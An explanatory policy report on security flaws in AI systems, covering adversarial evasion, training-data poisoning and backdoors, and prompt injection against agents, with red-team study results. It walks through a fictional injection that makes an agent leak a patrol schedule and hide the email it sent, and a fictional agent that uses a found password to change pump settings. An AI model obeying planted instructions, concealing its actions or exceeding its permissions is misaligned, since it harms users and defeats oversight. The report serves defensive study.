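# Security Vulnerabilities in AI Systems: National Security and Public Trust

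## What is a security vulnerability in an AI system, and when does it concern national security?

An AI system is a trained model together with the data, software, hardware and permissions it runs with. A security vulnerability in such a system is a weakness that an attacker can use to make the system break its owner's security requirements, for instance by giving wrong answers, leaking private information or ceasing to work. An incident is an event that does break those requirements, whether or not an attacker was involved. AI systems have the ordinary faults of software, but they also have weaknesses of their own, because a model's behaviour comes from patterns in data, not from rules a programmer wrote. Armed forces, public agencies, infrastructure operators and consumers now rely on such systems, so some of those weaknesses concern national security, though many do not.

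### The parts of an AI system

Most current AI systems use machine learning. Developers gather training data, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model reproduces the patterns in that data. The weights determine how the model behaves. The finished model takes inputs, such as a camera image or a typed question, and returns an output. An AI agent also takes actions through tools such as email, files, code or web browsing. These systems rely on hardware such as processors, memory, cameras and other sensors.

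A deployed product may contain several models. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of a self-driving car in which one model processes video, another processes laser or radar signals, and a third combines the two to make a decision, which a human driver may still overrule. Few owners build every part themselves. The outside data, models, code, chips and services that go into an AI system make up its AI supply chain, and a fault in any of them can end up in the finished product.

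Security specialists sort harms by which of three properties they damage: confidentiality (only the right people can see information), integrity (the system and its data are sound, and the system does what its owner intends) and availability (the system works when people need it). These properties apply to the parts of an AI system roughly as follows.

| Part | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
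|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Outsiders cannot learn who or what is in the data, even by questioning the finished model | Nobody has planted or altered examples | Developers can get at the data when they need to retrain |
| Weights | Nobody can copy the model or rebuild it from its answers | The weights carry no hidden behaviour | The owner can load and run the model |
| Inputs | Users' questions and documents stay private | Nobody has doctored what the model sees or reads | No input can stall or overload the model |
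| Tools | The agent passes on nothing to people without a right to it | The agent takes only actions its owner has authorised | The tools respond when the agent calls them |
| Hardware | Chips give nothing away, for example through electromagnetic emissions | Chips and sensors compute and record faithfully | The machines have power and spare capacity |

Integrity is a wider idea for AI systems than for ordinary software, where checking that nobody has changed a program's files gives some assurance. Comiter (2019), in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that a highly accurate model can still fail when an attacker alters its input, even if nobody has touched its data or code. Confidentiality is wider too. Lohn noted that a company can delete its patients' records after training a diagnostic model on them, and the model may still reveal whose records they were. Vassilev, Oprea and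 colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), follow their field in using the word "privacy" instead, because it covers both the theft of a model's design or weights and the exposure of its training data.

### Four problems that reports often mix

Discussion of "AI security" tends to run together four situations that need different remedies. The examples are fictional.

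- An attacker exploits an AI system. A smuggler paints a pattern on the roof of a lorry, and the image-recognition model in a border agency's drone takes the lorry for empty road.
- An AI system exceeds its limits with no attacker present. A water company asks an agent to look for savings in its pumping records. The agent comes across a stored password, logs in to the pump controls and lowers the pressure overnight.
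- A user misuses a working system. A benefits clerk asks the office's search assistant, which she has permission to use, for her former husband's new address, and it finds the right one.
- An attacker uses AI against ordinary software. A gang sets a coding model to search a hospital's billing program, which contains no AI, for a way in.

In these examples, only the smuggler exploited a vulnerability in an AI system. The water company had an incident and needs tighter permissions. An outsider could also have used the stored password. The benefits office needs access rules and a log of searches, and the hospital needs to repair its billing program.

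Some official documents distinguish between AI as the target of an attack and AI as a tool. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an independent body, reported to the president and Congress in March 2021. Its *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* lists five AI-related threats, with "Adversarial AI", where the AI system is the target, separate from "Accelerated Cyber Attacks", where AI is the tool. Vassilev and colleagues likewise exclude failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, and leave conventional attacks on the underlying computers to older cybersecurity taxonomies. People still confuse the two roles of AI partly because its use as a tool is better known. According to Brookings' *How to improve cybersecurity for artificial intelligence*, this is the setting in which many policymakers most often think about AI and security.

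Attacks on AI systems can overlap with misuse and conventional hacking, and can be hard to tell from accidents. Suppose the clerk's assistant refuses to give out home addresses and she words her request to get around the refusal. She is then attacking the system, not merely misusing it. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of attack "misuse enablement" because the attacker aims to defeat restrictions that the owner placed on the system. Conventional hacking can also help attackers deceive an AI system, since they can use a stolen dataset or a model's details to design a better deception. Attacks may be hardest to distinguish from accidents. Comiter argued that, because nobody fully understands what the most widely used models learn, it is difficult and perhaps impossible to tell whether a model is under attack or just performing badly. An investigator may therefore have to respond to an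 incident before knowing whether it was an attack or an accident.

### A test for national security

NSCAI defined a threat as an adversary's capability paired with a vulnerability that can create a harmful consequence, so a flaw alone is not yet a threat. It added that analysts can grade threats by seriousness, likelihood, imminence and tractability. This definition and points from the other early reports lead to four questions to ask about any flaw.

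Whether a vulnerability in an AI system concerns national security depends on who relies on the system, however the product is labeled. Lohn contrasted film recommenders, which few people have much reason to attack, with national security systems, which face well-resourced and highly motivated adversaries. A commercial translation model becomes a security matter once an intelligence unit relies on it to decide which intercepted messages to read, as does scheduling software once a power grid depends on it.

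Who could exploit the flaw depends on skill, motive and access. Access is often easier to get than it is with ordinary software. Lohn found that attack tools had already spread widely and that several kinds of attack need no entry to the victim's network. He also noted that making a model go wrong in some way is fairly easy, while making it go wrong in one chosen way usually takes more knowledge of the target. A vandal may manage the first kind of attack, but the second is more likely to come from a hostile intelligence service.

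Whether a vulnerability concerns national security depends partly on how far the harm would spread. Comiter warned of "monocultures", in which many organisations use one shared model and a single successful attack compromises every application built on it. He granted that sharing also has a benefit, because a specialist supplier can spend more on protection than each customer could alone. Herpig (2019), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, an early European treatment, added that a successful attack on one automated system can set off chain reactions in others that depend on it.

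Can anyone reverse the harm in time? That depends on whether somebody can notice and correct the damage before it becomes permanent. A moderator can take down a propaganda video that slipped past a filter, but nobody can call back stolen model weights or a launched missile. Because many machine-learning flaws have no patch, reversing the harm usually means relying on a fallback, such as a second sensor, a human operator or switching the system off. If the owner has no fallback, nobody can reverse the harm in time.

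The answers to the first two questions determine whether a security agency should deal with a flaw, and the answers to the other two determine how urgent it is. In the smuggler's case, one painted lorry that fools one drone is a matter for the border police. The same flaw concerns national security if the same model watches every crossing, a hostile state knows the pattern, and nobody would discover the deception until the cargo had reached its destination. For failures without an attacker, such as the water company's, the second question becomes "what could set it off?" and the other three stay the same. The answers are matters of degree, so two careful analysts could disagree about them, but their disagreement would be about something specific.

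### Where the concern came from

Research on AI vulnerabilities began before policymakers took an interest in it around 2019. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters.

Writing for the policy readers of Harvard's Belfer Center, Comiter, then a doctoral candidate in computer science at the university, claimed that "AI attacks" differ in kind from earlier cyberattacks. Earlier attacks exploit bugs or human mistakes that can be corrected, whereas AI attacks exploit limits inherent in the learning methods. A model learns from a finite set of examples, and an attacker can invent endless variations that the examples never covered. The attacker need not hack anything or even use a computer, since a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can mislead a car's vision model. Comiter argued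 that this also affects the old debate over whether governments should disclose the flaws they find. Secrecy protects AI systems less than ordinary software, because their flaws are already widely known and have no remedy, while a secret software flaw is usually simple to fix once disclosed.

In Boston Global Forum's *Professor Christo Wilson comments on the report by Belfer Center* (2019), Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, called the report "pretty decent" but quibbled that security researchers already knew these attacks as "adversarial learning". The correction is fair, since Comiter had brought a known technical problem to people who could legislate about it. The concern had reached the national commission by November of that year, when Waltzman and Szayna answered its co-chairs' call for ideas in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (2019).

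Lohn was more exact about what made the flaws unusual. He argued that they are hard to fix, which makes them more like faults in hardware than faults in software, which a vendor can patch. Attackers can often exploit them with little or no access to the victim's system, which also gives defenders less chance to notice an attack. Lohn disagreed with Comiter about the consequences. Comiter had opened with a terrorist who paralyzes a city's traffic by putting $1.50 worth of tape on stop signs. Lohn replied that the trick does damage only if the car then drives into a busy intersection. A car that also knows intersections usually have stop signs, watches other vehicles and detects cross-traffic by laser may well stop anyway. Lohn's argument is the stronger one here, because a flaw in a model is not automatically a flaw in the system around it, but this protects only systems whose owners have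 built in such redundancy.

In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) told the US government that attacks on AI are related to traditional cyber activity but distinct from it, because they can come from any domain, civilian or military, where AI assists action. The Commission held that such attacks were already affecting commercial systems and that protection had been an afterthought. As evidence, it cited a survey in which three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The sample was small, and the survey measured readiness rather than how often attacks occur.

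The central technical claim has held up well. In 2025 Vassilev and colleagues still found no security proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms like those cryptographers have for some of theirs. The main evidence for most defences is that they have appeared to work so far, and theorists have begun to prove limits on what several common ones can achieve. The claim that everything here is new is harder to defend. Language models take in instructions and data through a single channel, and the NIST taxonomy compares the resulting weakness to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old way of inserting commands into a database through a form meant for data.

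### The attack families

Vassilev and colleagues divide AI systems into predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Their main families of attack are these:

- Evasion alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it.
- Poisoning corrupts the making of a model, through its training data (data poisoning) or directly through its weights (model poisoning), and can leave a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.
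- Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or about the model itself, often just by sending queries and studying the answers.
- Supply-chain attacks plant the corruption in a dataset, model or component that other developers then build on.
- Direct prompting attacks come from the system's own user, who words requests so as to defeat its restrictions (a "jailbreak") or to draw out hidden information.
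- Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, who places instructions in a web page, email or document that the system later reads, so that it obeys the attacker and often harms its own user.

The taxonomy also classifies attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data, a black-box attacker has little or none and can only send queries, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Black-box attacks are the most practical because the attacker uses the same interface as any customer. Researchers study white-box attacks to learn how a system would perform in the worst case.

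### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that reliance. The two do not always match, and NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* acknowledges that people over-trust machines in some contexts and under-trust them in others. Acceptance is distinct from both and means people's willingness to use a system or to tolerate its use on them. A traveller may accept a face scanner she does not trust because she would otherwise miss her flight.

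Security assurance should connect trust in a system to its trustworthiness. It is evidence, which others can check, that the system meets stated security requirements. One source of this evidence is red-teaming, in which authorised testers try to break a system to find its weaknesses. NSCAI took its wording from an international engineering standard, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" and requires stronger grounds when people depend more heavily on a system. By that rule, evidence good enough for a film recommender would be far too weak for an air-defence radar.

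Attackers can also target trust directly. Comiter listed degrading faith in a system as one of their goals. For example, an intruder who makes a camera alarm mistake every stray cat for a burglar may get its owners to switch it off. Attackers can exploit excessive trust as well. Vassilev and colleagues observe that an attacker who controls a generative system's output can turn users' reliance on the system against them.

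## How can attackers exploit what a model has learned?

Of the main types of attack, evasion and data poisoning most directly exploit what a model has learned. Evasion targets the trained model, while poisoning corrupts the data it learns from.

### How small changes add up

In a linear model, the simplest kind, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs:

s = w·x + b

Here x is the list of inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, w is the list of weights, one per input, and b is a constant. To compute w·x, the model multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose the model reports a stop sign whenever s is above zero.

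An attacker wants to push the score below zero but may change each input by no more than a small amount, ε, so that nobody notices. The best plan is to lower every input that has a positive weight by ε and raise every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each change then pulls the score down by ε times the size of that input's weight, and the total is:

largest change in s = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

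If a model has 1,000 inputs with weights of size 0.1, an attacker can change each input by ε = 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, for a total of 1.0. A score of +0.6 becomes −0.4, and the model no longer classifies the input as a stop sign, although no individual value has changed by more than 0.01.

Random changes of the same size have far less effect. If each input moved up or down by 0.01 with equal probability, most of the contributions would cancel, and the score would typically change by about 0.03. A model can therefore do well on grainy pictures and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes.

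This account comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which points out that the possible shift in the score grows with the number of inputs, even if the change to each input stays the same size. Photographs have far more than 1,000 inputs, so an attacker can get the same effect with much smaller changes to each one. Many digital images already discard brightness differences below 1/255 of the full range, and changes of about that size can be enough.

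### From linear scores to deep networks

A deep network passes its inputs through many layers, so it has no single list of weights to read off. For any one picture, however, a computer can calculate the gradient, which gives the effect on the model's error of making each pixel slightly brighter. Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient in place of the weights and moved every pixel by ε in whichever direction raised the error. With an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, one network misread 89.4% of the altered pictures of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read digits altered by that much. With photographs, an invisible change of 0.007 per pixel changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network.

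Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks fail because they are too linear. On this account, the nearly linear components that designers favour because they make networks easier to train also make them fragile. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this, reporting markedly non-linear behaviour even very close to an input, and more of it in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The sum above is exact for linear models but only a rough guide to deep ones. The attack works on both, whatever the full explanation is.

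Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, which most attackers do not have. But an attack can often work without them, because an image altered to fool one model frequently fools others, including models with a different design or different training data. An attacker can alter an image to fool a freely available model, then try it on the target.

### Evasion in front of a camera

An attacker who wants to fool a camera prints a sticker or poster, because they cannot set individual pixels in the camera's image. The print has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first such success against a commercial product, a car's sign-recognition system, in real driving and without inside knowledge of the system.

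Attacks succeeded much less often in broader tests. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) took published methods for hiding stop signs and 25 mph signs and tried them on four car models from best-selling US brands. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, the attack worked every time against certain functions, and in one such case the original paper had reported a success rate below 20%.

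Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to a design feature they had not expected. Once one of these cars detects a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it. A sticker meant to hide a sign must therefore work at every moment when the car might detect the sign, because a single detection is enough to store it. A forged sign has to be detected only once, because the car then remembers it in the same way.

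Suppose a car checks for a sign ten times, and each check is independent (real ones are not). A hiding sticker has to work on every check, so one that works 90% of the time on each would succeed only 35% of the time. A forged sign has to work only once, so one that works 10% of the time on each check would succeed 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks to account for the car's memory, some with reported success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even where the attacker knew everything about the model.

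In his dispute with Comiter over taped stop signs, Lohn argued that fooling a model is not the same as fooling the car that uses it. The road tests support him for hidden signs. The memory gives no such protection against forged signs and may make them more effective, although Wang and colleagues derived this mathematically and their road tests focused on hidden signs.

There are similar doubts about attacks on military AI. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study from the research organisation RAND that Lohn co-wrote, examined attacks meant to hide objects from the US Defense Department's AI systems. It found many of these attacks infeasible, because the attacker would need to know too much about the system or would have no practical way to deliver the attack. Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National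 Laboratories in the US, add in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that an intruder already inside the computers will often find it easier to tamper with the system directly.

Physical evasion is therefore unreliable against a randomly chosen target but can be completely reliable against particular systems. A low average success rate does not protect the owner of a vulnerable system, and owners cannot know whether theirs is vulnerable without testing it. The smuggler with a painted lorry also has to find out whether the border agency's model is one that fails.

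### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Evasion exploits weaknesses that training happened to leave. Poisoning lets the attacker choose the weakness.

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors across all the examples. Suppose an attacker adds to the training data some pictures of stop signs that carry a small yellow square, each labeled "speed limit". The model can reduce its errors on those pictures by treating the square as the mark of a speed limit sign. This adds no errors on the clean pictures, which have no squares. The finished model reads ordinary stop signs correctly and misreads any that carry a yellow square. Smith and Ingram use this case, from an experiment published in 2017, to illustrate a backdoor. The owner's accuracy tests would not detect the backdoor, because the test pictures have no yellow squares.

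Cruder forms of poisoning only make the model worse, for example by swapping the labels "harmless" and "malicious" on some of the files that a virus detector learns from. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this sabotage and distinguish it from subversion, in which the attacker plants hidden behaviour that serves their own ends. They consider sabotage fairly easy to detect, since routine performance checks will catch it. Subversion is harder to detect because poisoned data leaves no altered line of code for a security tool to flag.

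Attackers can poison a language model's training data at two stages. Developers first pretrain the model on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can post. They then post-train it on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker usually needs an insider or a compromised contractor to poison the post-training data.

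### The 250-document study

Earlier research on pretraining assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models would be safer than small ones, because they train on so much text that writing and placing even 0.1% of it would be impractical for an attacker.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The study was a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each model received at least the standard amount of text for its size, about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, except for some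 smaller models that received half that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each dataset. Counting repeat runs, they trained 72 models.

The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and it was meant to make the model write gibberish. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. To measure success, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's writing, a score of how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 points already means visibly damaged text.

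The rise exceeded 200 points at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, and the models wrote normally when the trigger was absent. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens, so an attacker relying on the old assumption of 0.1% would have prepared about 600 times as much text as needed. One possible reason is that larger models see more clean text but also learn more from each example, and the two effects roughly offset each other.

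The study left open whether attackers can plant more dangerous behaviours by poisoning pretraining data. The researchers planted only two behaviours this way: gibberish, a nuisance that users would notice at once, and a switch from English to German. They did get an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, but only by poisoning the fine-tuning data, which an outsider posting on the web cannot normally reach. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

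Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a few samples can poison language models "of any size", but the experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters and cannot support such a broad conclusion.

### How far the finding extends

Later work supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but it does not support 250 as a general threshold. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of about 50 examples when fine-tuning models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (2026) planted hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter model over 161 training runs. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common at about 1,000. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the run's random starting point. The number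 an attacker needs evidently varies with the behaviour, the model and the stage of training.

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to answer in German whenever the prompt contained the name Michael. Training on the poisoned examples alone produced no German. In a dataset of fixed size, the backdoor was strongest when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and the model answered 58.7% of the trigger prompts in German. The share of poisoned data evidently matters in some settings, but a larger share does not always make the backdoor stronger. A developer who tested a suspect batch of data by itself could wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

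The most direct evidence that poisoned training data can cause harmful behaviour comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of three small models, then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer. The backdoor survived this post-training, which used only clean data. When the trigger was ordinary text that might already be on the victim's machine, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter agent. When the trigger was a rare string that somebody would have to put where the agent would read it, the largest agent's figure was only 10.5%. Standard capability tests did not reveal the backdoor, as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter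 models scored 58.5% on average and the clean one 58.3%.

Counting an attack as successful if it works once in 32 attempts is reasonable for an agent that many people use all day, but it overstates the danger of any single use. The success rate also fell steeply with less poison. With 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the rare trigger produced the harmful action on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish with a similar amount of poisoned text, 250 longer documents totaling about 420,000 tokens. The comparison is rough because their models had not gone through post-training, while those in the other study had, and Hu and colleagues did not try the stronger trigger with so little poison.

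Results from other studies differ on whether post-training removes a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated a backdoor planted earlier in fine-tuning. The same type of training had almost no effect on Hu and colleagues' backdoor, which measured 92.0% before the training and 91.3% after.

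*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested a mild planted bias, a preference for one company over a rival, and found that larger models kept less of it after instruction training. The share that survived dropped from about 40% in the smallest model to under 15% at 709 million parameters. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. The two studies planted different behaviours and used different post-training, so their results may not really conflict, but nobody can yet say with confidence whether the largest commercial models are more or less exposed than smaller ones.

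An attacker also has to get the poison into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of doing this by posting text in web page comment sections, using simulations to avoid polluting real sites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Together, these rates give a chance of about 0.13% per page. To get 250 documents into the data, an attacker would have to target between 100,000 and 1 million pages, which is a lot for one person but feasible for automated software. Planting text in online advertisements did not work, because the text never reached the extracted data.

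Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned text first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. This advantage helps only if the developer can detect the poisoning.

### Why retraining is not a patch

A model's weaknesses come from the examples it learned from and from optimisation, the process that fits its weights to those examples, so there are no faulty lines of code for an engineer to correct. Optimisation does nothing to secure the model's behaviour on inputs unlike any in the data.

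Developers can make a model less vulnerable to evasion by adding altered images to its training data. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a digit-reading network, its error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. On the images it still misread, its average confidence was 81.4%. These figures apply only to the kind of attack used in the training. Training on random noise barely helped, as expected, because random changes cancel out. CSET finds more generally that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix them only partly and add significant cost or reduce performance. Because lower error rates on known attacks don't guarantee protection against new ones, some researchers pursue provable robustness, a mathematical guarantee against changes up to a set size.

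Backdoors are also hard to remove. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, studied the problem in a programme called TrojAI, announced in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to detect a backdoor in a finished model. One is to look for statistical oddities in the weights, which is fast but much less effective on large models. The other is to work backwards to reconstruct the trigger, which is more effective but takes far more computing. Reese and colleagues call completely removing a detected backdoor an unsolved scientific problem, because defenders cannot be certain that nothing remains. Large language models are the hardest case because they have too many possible inputs for the older search methods to be practical.

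Retraining from scratch discards the corrupted weights, but it is expensive, and the backdoor returns if the poisoned documents are still in the data. To prevent that, a filter would have to catch nearly all of them. Continuing to train the existing model on clean data costs less, but the evidence that it works is mixed. It slowly weakened the backdoor that Souly and colleagues had planted, while in *Homeopathic Learning*, clean examples mixed in with the poisoned ones made the backdoor stronger.

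Retraining can also create new vulnerabilities without an attacker. TrojAI researchers found that models often learn "natural" trojans, which are false shortcuts in ordinary data. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a model may learn to look for grass, and an attacker could exploit that much like a planted trigger. Retraining on new data may remove some of these shortcuts and add others. It is less clear how often this happens in practice, but owners have good reason to test a retrained model as if it were new.

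In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, another RAND study, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) examined the whole range of such flaws in generative AI. They analyzed the systems on paper, looking for what could go wrong at each point, from the training data and the step that splits text into tokens, through the layers of the network, to the interfaces people use. They identified 31 classes of vulnerability, most of them fundamentally different from traditional software flaws. In their summary, they describe "many" of the classes as only partially patchable but give no count. They rate training data as the greatest overall risk and identify the places where a running model takes in text as major points of exposure, partly because of prompt injection.

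The number 31 depends on how finely the analysts divided the systems, and a list of places where flaws can arise does not show which ones attackers will use. Those can be far fewer, since RAND found earlier that many attacks on military AI were infeasible. Regardless of the exact count, Alhajjar and colleagues recommend that owners treat some of these weaknesses as permanent and limit the damage through measures such as tracing where data came from, restricting what the system may do and monitoring its behaviour. Hu and colleagues similarly conclude that an agent with a backdoor must eventually issue a harmful command, whatever the trigger, and that a separate check can block that command before the computer runs it.

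## How can attackers take over AI agents and the systems around a model?

An attacker can make an AI agent issue a harmful command without altering its training data. The most direct way is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads. Attackers can also tamper with the models, software, add-ons and hardware the agent depends on.

### How planted text becomes an action

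A language model receives the owner's rules, the user's request and any outside text, such as a web page or an email, as a single sequence of tokens. Developers label the parts and train the model to favour the owner's instructions, but the labels are also tokens, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow the wrong text.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models for the government. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes agent hijacking as the latest form of an old security problem. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, by sending the command and the data separately, but language models have no separate channel for data.

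A model cannot send an email or open a file on its own. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains that a program called a wrapper sits between the model and its tools. The wrapper gives the model the user's request and a list of tools. To use a tool, the model writes a specially formatted request, and the wrapper runs the tool and returns the result to the model, usually without telling the user. This cycle repeats until the model has an answer, and each result can add text written by someone else to the model's input.

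Suppose a port authority gives its purchasing officer an agent that can read her email, search the authority's shared files and send messages with attachments. An attack on this invented agent could go as follows:

1. An outsider emails the officer what looks like a supplier's price list. It includes a passage, which she is unlikely to notice, telling the agent to send the port's patrol schedule to an outside address.
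2. The next morning she asks the agent to summarise her new mail. The model requests the email tool, and the wrapper adds the text of the messages to the model's input.
3. The model treats the outsider's passage as part of the job and asks to search the shared files for the schedule.
4. The wrapper checks that the agent may search those files, finds that it may, and returns the schedule.
5. The model asks to send a message with the schedule attached, and the wrapper sends it.
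6. The agent gives the officer an accurate summary of her mail and leaves out the message it has just sent.

The leak was possible because the agent had three permissions: it could read text from anyone who had the officer's address, open files unrelated to her request, and send them to any address without asking her. Nobody stole a password, and every tool worked as designed. Removing any one of the three permissions would have stopped this leak but not every attack, because an agent that can't send files may still be able to delete them.

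### What tests have measured

CAISI's first published experiments, from January 2025, used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent encounters planted instructions while doing a legitimate task. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models. The strongest existing attack hijacked it 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks against this model and tested them on tasks they had held back, where the attacks succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three simulated settings they weren't designed for. CAISI's account does not include the number of trials, but a 70-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The hijacking rate evidently depends on the testers' effort as well as on the model.

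In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four US models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login credentials. NIST's announcement omits the sample sizes and the rates behind this ratio, but press accounts give some rates. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that DeepSeek's R1 tried to leak two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship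 and Cost Concerns* reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading US model in none.

The US government presented the comparison as a competition between nations, and the commerce secretary said it showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The gap between the tested models was large, but it does not show that US models in general are safe from hijacking, because CAISI left out Google's models. In a later public contest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than any other model, including DeepSeek's V3.1. CAISI also ran the DeepSeek models on its own computers, so its results do not cover any extra filters in DeepSeek's online service.

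The security company Gray Swan ran that contest in late 2025 with a $40,000 prize pool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and eight for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks for help with urgent email, and the attacker tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read. To count, an attack had to make the agent take the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, not mention it in its final reply.

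The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Every model failed at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (about 12,000 attempts) to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 19,600 attempts). Attacks succeeded most often against tool-calling agents (4.82%), followed by computer-use agents (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). Robustness depended more on the model's family than on its general ability.

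The real risk could be higher or lower than these rates suggest. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages few real attackers would have. Most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to fool. But attacks counted only if the model also concealed them, which lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate, but failed to conceal it in roughly half of those cases.

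Attacks also carry over from one model to another. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, depending on the model, while attacks that had worked only against weak models rarely worked against strong ones. One group of nearly identical attack texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit shared weaknesses in how models follow instructions.

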